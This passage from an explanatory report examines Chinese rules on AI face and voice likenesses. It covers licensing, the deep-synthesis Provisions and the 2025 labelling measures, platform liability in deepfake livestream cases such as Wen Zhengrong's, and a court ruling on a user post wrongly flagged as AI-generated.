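Zhang Linghan, the scholar at Zhu's university, says producers are tempted to use AI likenesses because they can cut the cost of a production from millions of yuan to tens of thousands, and the time from months to days. In 2026 the actors Joey Wong (王祖贤), Lawrence Ng (吴启华) and Vincent Chiao (焦恩俊) licensed AI versions of their younger selves. Platforms also let members of the public license their likenesses, and *AI形象授权是好生意吗* (经济日报, 2026) discusses a widely shared story about someone who earned 3,500 yuan in three days by "selling their face". That is more than Peng received for a face used without permission. If courts keep awards that low, a producer who expects few victims to sue has little financial reason to buy a licence.

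A licence can also give away more than the seller intends. Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* warns that a company can reuse a face licensed for one AI advertisement indefinitely, and that the law has not caught up. Under the Civil Code, courts must interpret unclear terms in a portrait licence in favour of the person shown, and either side can end a licence that sets no clear period by giving reasonable notice. But ending a contract does not remove a face from a trained model or from copies the buyer has already passed on.

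A careful licence would name the product, media and period it covers. It would also say whether the buyer may train a model on the face, mix it with other faces or transfer it to another company, and what the buyer must delete when the licence ends. Voice licences need the same detail, as Yin's case showed. Chinese regulators published draft rules on digital humans in April 2026, but it is unclear whether they have issued a final version. For now, people who sell their likeness depend mostly on their contracts.

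## What must service providers and platforms do?

A harmful deepfake usually involves the person who made it, the company whose tool that person used, and the platform that showed it to the public, and the law has to divide responsibility among them. In an April 2026 comment on "face theft", Zhang Linghan partly blamed gaps in regulation, which had not kept pace with the technology. The Provisions left one such gap because they give detailed duties to the companies that make synthetic content but hardly any to the platforms that spread it.

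### A clip's path through the Provisions

Suppose someone uses a phone app to put an actor's face on another person's body. The official text of the Provisions attaches these duties to the clip and to the app:

| Stage | Duty | Who bears it | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Verify the user's real identity, for example by phone or identity number | Service provider | 9 |
| Making the clip | Review what the user puts in and what comes out, by software or by hand | Service provider | 10 |
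| Output | Add an implicit label and keep logs | Service provider | 16 |
| Output | Add an explicit label if the clip could mislead the public | Service provider | 17 |
| Afterwards | Do not delete, alter or hide either label | Everyone | 18 |
| Illegal or harmful content turns up | Deal with it, keep records, report it, and warn, restrict or ban the user | Service provider | 10 |
| Someone complains | Run an easy complaints channel and publish its procedure and time limits | Service provider | 12 |
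| The clip spreads false information | Correct the rumour, keep records and report it | Service provider | 11 |
| The service could sway or mobilise the public | File the algorithm with the regulator | Service provider, technical supporter | 19 |
| The tool makes or edits faces or voices | Carry out a security assessment or hire a specialist to do it | Service provider, technical supporter | 15 |
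| The app goes on sale | Check the assessment and filing, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules | App store | 13 |

Article 20 also requires a security assessment for any new product or function that could sway or mobilise the public. The technical supporter has fewer duties than the provider, and does not have to register the app's users or review or label their clips.

Two of these duties are weaker than they look. For the review under Article 10, a provider must keep a library of features that identify illegal and harmful material. The library works best on material that resembles something already in it, so it may miss a new face swap of a private person that looks like an ordinary home video. Article 12 requires the provider to publish a time limit for answering complaints but does not set the limit itself, so a slow company can comply by publishing a long one.

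Since the Provisions set no fines, the penalty for a breach depends on which other law the company has broken. Serious misuse of face data, for instance, can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the company's previous year's turnover under the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 22 calls for heavier penalties where the consequences are serious, and leaves public-order offences and crimes to the police and the courts. If regulators find a considerable security risk, Article 21 also lets them order a provider or technical supporter to suspend new registrations, updates or other services until it has fixed the problem.

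A video site that only hosts the finished clip does not offer deep synthesis, so it is not a service provider and most of the table does not apply to it. It still had some duties, though. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study of how the labelling rules work in practice, points to the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Platforms covered by those rules had to label synthetic content before spreading it further, but only after discovering that it lacked a label.

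### What the labelling measures added

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which three other agencies issued jointly with it, took effect on 1 September 2025. They oblige content platforms to look. A platform must check each file's data for an implicit label, give users a way to declare synthetic content, and search for signs of synthesis where it finds neither a label nor a declaration. It then marks the content according to the evidence:

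| What the platform has | How it marks the content |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the file's data | Confirmed as synthetic |
| No implicit label, but a declaration by the user | Possibly synthetic |
| Neither, but traces of synthesis | Suspected to be synthetic |

Users must make the declaration when they publish. App stores must now also ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and check how the apps label it.

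The measures also specify what labels must include. According to 央视网, the implicit label records that the content is synthetic, along with the provider's name or code and a number for the item. A video must carry its explicit label on the opening frame and near the player, while an audio clip needs a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal. China's first mandatory national standard on AI specifies details such as the width of the mark. The measures do not replace the Provisions, and their Chinese text refers to Article 17 of the Provisions for the services that must add explicit labels.

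A provider may lawfully supply a clip without a visible mark only if the user asks for it, the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and the provider keeps the logs for at least six months. The clip must still carry the implicit label. OCPL found that Dreamina, an image and video generator owned by ByteDance, puts a watermark on free users' output and offers paying users output without one. An exemption that makes sense for an illustrator is therefore available to anyone with a subscription.

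Everything then depends on the implicit label, which is easily lost. A screenshot, a change of format or a re-export from editing software can strip it from the file's data. Article 18 bans the deliberate removal of labels, yet OCPL found removal tools for sale on the shopping site Taobao and free on the code-sharing site GitHub.

If the label has been removed and the user doesn't disclose that the content is synthetic, the platform has to rely on human reviewers and classifiers, which are programs trained to tell synthetic content from real. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91 per cent on fully synthetic images but only 55 per cent when AI had altered just part of a real one. Other detectors' scores fell by up to 40 percentage points on images from a newer model. These figures come from still images, but they are bad news for anyone whose face a scammer has stolen,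 because a face swap is also a partial edit, in which the body, room and lighting are real.

Sources disagree about how much content now carries a label. In early June 2026, OCPL still found many obviously synthetic videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote (小红书), a large social network. 央视网 reported in October that the great majority of AI videos had labels. Neither source gives a count, and labeling may have improved between the two reports.

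央视网 also describes a batch of videos about boys, all called "Xiaohai", whose invented hardships moved viewers to buy goods to help them. The videos carried AI labels, but people scrolling on a phone easily missed the label or did not connect it with the story. On 30 September 2026 regulators began a campaign against fake personas in short videos, and told platforms not to relax their checks on content just because it had an AI label.

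### Who answers to the victim?

A company owes most of these duties to the state. A person who wants a video removed, or wants damages, has to rely on the Civil Code. Under its rules for online services, the victim sends the platform a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. The platform must pass the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting the video. If the platform delays, it shares liability for the additional harm. If it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing, it shares liability even without a notice.

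Lawmakers wrote this scheme for sites that store other people's material, and it fits AI companies badly because an image generator produces the picture itself. At a conference in July 2026, Wang Yanjie, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, said that AI had broken down the division between supplying content and supplying technology. *从“AI偷脸”到“大模型虚假输出”，司法如何追赶技术狂奔的速度？* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that Wang wants courts to treat an AI provider as both a content producer and a platform. Judges from the internet courts of Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou agreed that liability should depend on the degree of control and fault.

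The Guangzhou court had already applied this idea to a chatbot. A user asked whether an institution was "legitimate", the chatbot said it was not, and the institution sued. The court looked at whether the provider's data were credible, whether its technology met the current standard and whether anyone had intervened in the answer. It also considered that "legitimate" is vague and that a yes-or-no question had pushed the system towards a flat answer, so it declined to put all the responsibility on the provider. By the same reasoning, a person who tricks a face-swap app's filters should bear more of the blame than one who uses a celebrity template the app offers on its front page.

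On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinion on AI disputes, which guides judges on such questions. It has 24 articles, according to Bhatia (2026), in *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test*, a post on the blog of a company that sells deepfake detection. Besides the rule on recognisable likenesses, the Opinion provides that a company's liability should match its control and duty of care, that companies are expected to act after notice, and that courts can order a quick stop to a harm. Article 997 of the Civil Code provides a basis for such orders. A person can ask for one by showing that someone is infringing, or is about to infringe, their personality rights, and that delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. If a fake livestream sells its stock in one night, an order within days helps more than a judgment a year later, but it may still come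 too late.

It is still unclear what "control" means for platforms. 人民网 (2026), the website of the party newspaper People's Daily, suggests in a comment called *从“换脸”到“融脸”，边界怎么守？* that it should depend on whether the platform helped select or review a video, displayed its cover, put it in a ranking, recommended it by algorithm or shared the income, and whether it acted promptly on complaints. The comment does not bind courts, but it fits the short-drama ruling of March 2026, in which the company that showed the drama was liable for failing to review it. Recommendation is the hardest factor, because the large video platforms recommend nearly everything they host. If that alone created a high duty of care, the distinction between a passive host and an active promoter would disappear.

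### Fifty fake accounts in a day

Impersonations of the actress Wen Zhengrong (温峥嵘) tested the new measures about two months after they took effect. In early November 2025, she appeared to be hosting three livestreams at once, in different clothes and selling different products. Jiang (2025), in *AI deepfakes spur calls for more control*, reports that the sellers had either cut up old recordings of her or run her earlier livestreams through deep synthesis software, which also altered the voice. Her staff reported about 50 fake accounts in one day. Platforms closed some of them, but others soon reappeared in a new form.

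Several duties should have stopped this. Her staff said that some sellers used AI functions in ordinary video-editing apps. The operators of those apps are service providers, so they had to verify the sellers' identities, review the clips and label them. The platforms had to look for the labels. But some merchants put the label in an obscure corner or covered it up. Li Ya, a Beijing lawyer, said that sellers who broke the rules could open new accounts at will and at almost no cost. Real-name registration ought to make that difficult. Either the platforms did not bar the people behind the closed accounts, or those people had registered under other names.

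Labelling could not have identified every fake. A seller who splices old recordings of Wen without using AI has made no synthetic content, so neither the Provisions nor the labelling measures require a label. Wen's portrait right covers those clips too.

Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, reported that week that in a campaign begun in October it had acted against 11,000 accounts for impersonation, taken down more than 6,700 products and removed over 10,000 videos that faked Wen's face and voice to sell things. It had also frozen sellers' takings, which probably deters them more than losing an account they can replace. Li Liang, a deputy president of Douyin Group, denied that the fake livestreams had run on Douyin. That may be true, since the company's figures cover videos, while the scandal concerned livestreams. But 10,000 fake videos of one actress suggest that people could upload them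 almost as fast as Douyin deleted them. Wen had pinned a warning about impostors to her account seven months earlier, in April 2025.

### "Platforms cannot catch everything"

Li Liang called detection a challenge for the whole industry and described a game of cat and mouse with impersonators. The volume of content supports his view. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to OCPL, while one two-month official campaign removed 960,000 items of all kinds, equal to less than 1 per cent of one day's video uploads. The head of content safety at a news platform admitted, in an article carried by East View Press, that AI images and videos may go unflagged for hours. The same article describes an account that used AI to produce 4,000 to 7,000 false news items a day.

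This is a good argument against expecting a platform to find every fake unaided, but it does not explain slow reactions to fakes that someone has already found. The actress Wu Yue, whose likeness a seller used to promote skin cream, gave up on the complaints system because it was too slow and posted about the video on social media. The video disappeared soon afterwards. The AI drama that allegedly copied 17 actors from *Dream of the Red Chamber* carried no AI label, as Zheng Chao reports, and came down on the evening the controversy spread in November 2026. Evidently a platform can remove a video within hours when a famous person complains in public. A blogger with a few thousand followers has no such option, so a fixed deadline for answering complaints would help more than another duty to detect fakes.

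The objection is even weaker for short dramas, because a platform that selects and promotes a series can check it before release. Hongguo (红果), a short-drama platform, removed content on a large scale in early 2026. Press reports give the figures 1,718 and 670 but disagree on how they relate. Neither figure shows how many people watched the content before Hongguo removed it, or how much infringing material stayed up.

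Platforms could also check whether the person shown in a clip has authorised the seller to promote the product, as experts who spoke to 央视网 propose. This would be easier than detecting synthetic clips, since there are far fewer sellers than uploaders. Asking for a contract also works equally well against a face swap and a spliced recording. Bhatia argues that most detection software tests for the wrong thing, because it estimates whether a clip is synthetic, while the Supreme People's Court asks whether a real person is recognisable in it. Bhatia's company has a commercial interest in this debate, but the point is sound. Checking authorisation would do less for private individuals, because a platform would need a database of everybody's faces to recognise them, and many people would reasonably consider that worse than the problem.

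OCPL concludes that regulators should aim to limit fakes enough to preserve trust, rather than aim for perfect detection. It notes that China has no binding standard for how well a platform must detect synthetic content. Without one, a platform cannot know when it has done enough, and a court has to decide afterwards whether its effort was reasonable.

### When the platform flags a real person's work

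Platforms under pressure to catch more fakes also raise more false alarms. One content platform decided that AI had written an answer posted by a user named Tang, hid the answer and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed unsuccessfully, then sued. The Beijing Internet Court (2026) explains in its summary of the case, *平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务*, that the platform relied on an automated check and a human review, but refused to say how either worked because the method was a trade secret.

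The court accepted that the platform could review posts for AI content, but held that it needed a reasonable basis for its decision and had to explain it in terms a user could understand. Asking Tang for drafts was unrealistic, since people write such answers on the spot without keeping drafts. The platform had to restore the post and delete the violation from its records.

*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law article, criticises the labelling measures for lacking rules on remedies, and Tang's case supplies part of what is missing. Disputes over platforms' penalties against users and merchants are growing fast. The Beijing Internet Court received 311 in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026, according to 央广网 (2026) in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”*. Most of these may have nothing to do with AI, because the category also covers shopping, livestreaming and local services.

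The ruling makes it riskier for platforms to punish users on the basis of a "suspected" mark. A classifier often produces only a score, which is a poor explanation to give a judge. A cautious platform might therefore attach the mark but leave the post up, and remove posts or ban users only when it has the file's data, an original recording or a complaint from the person shown.
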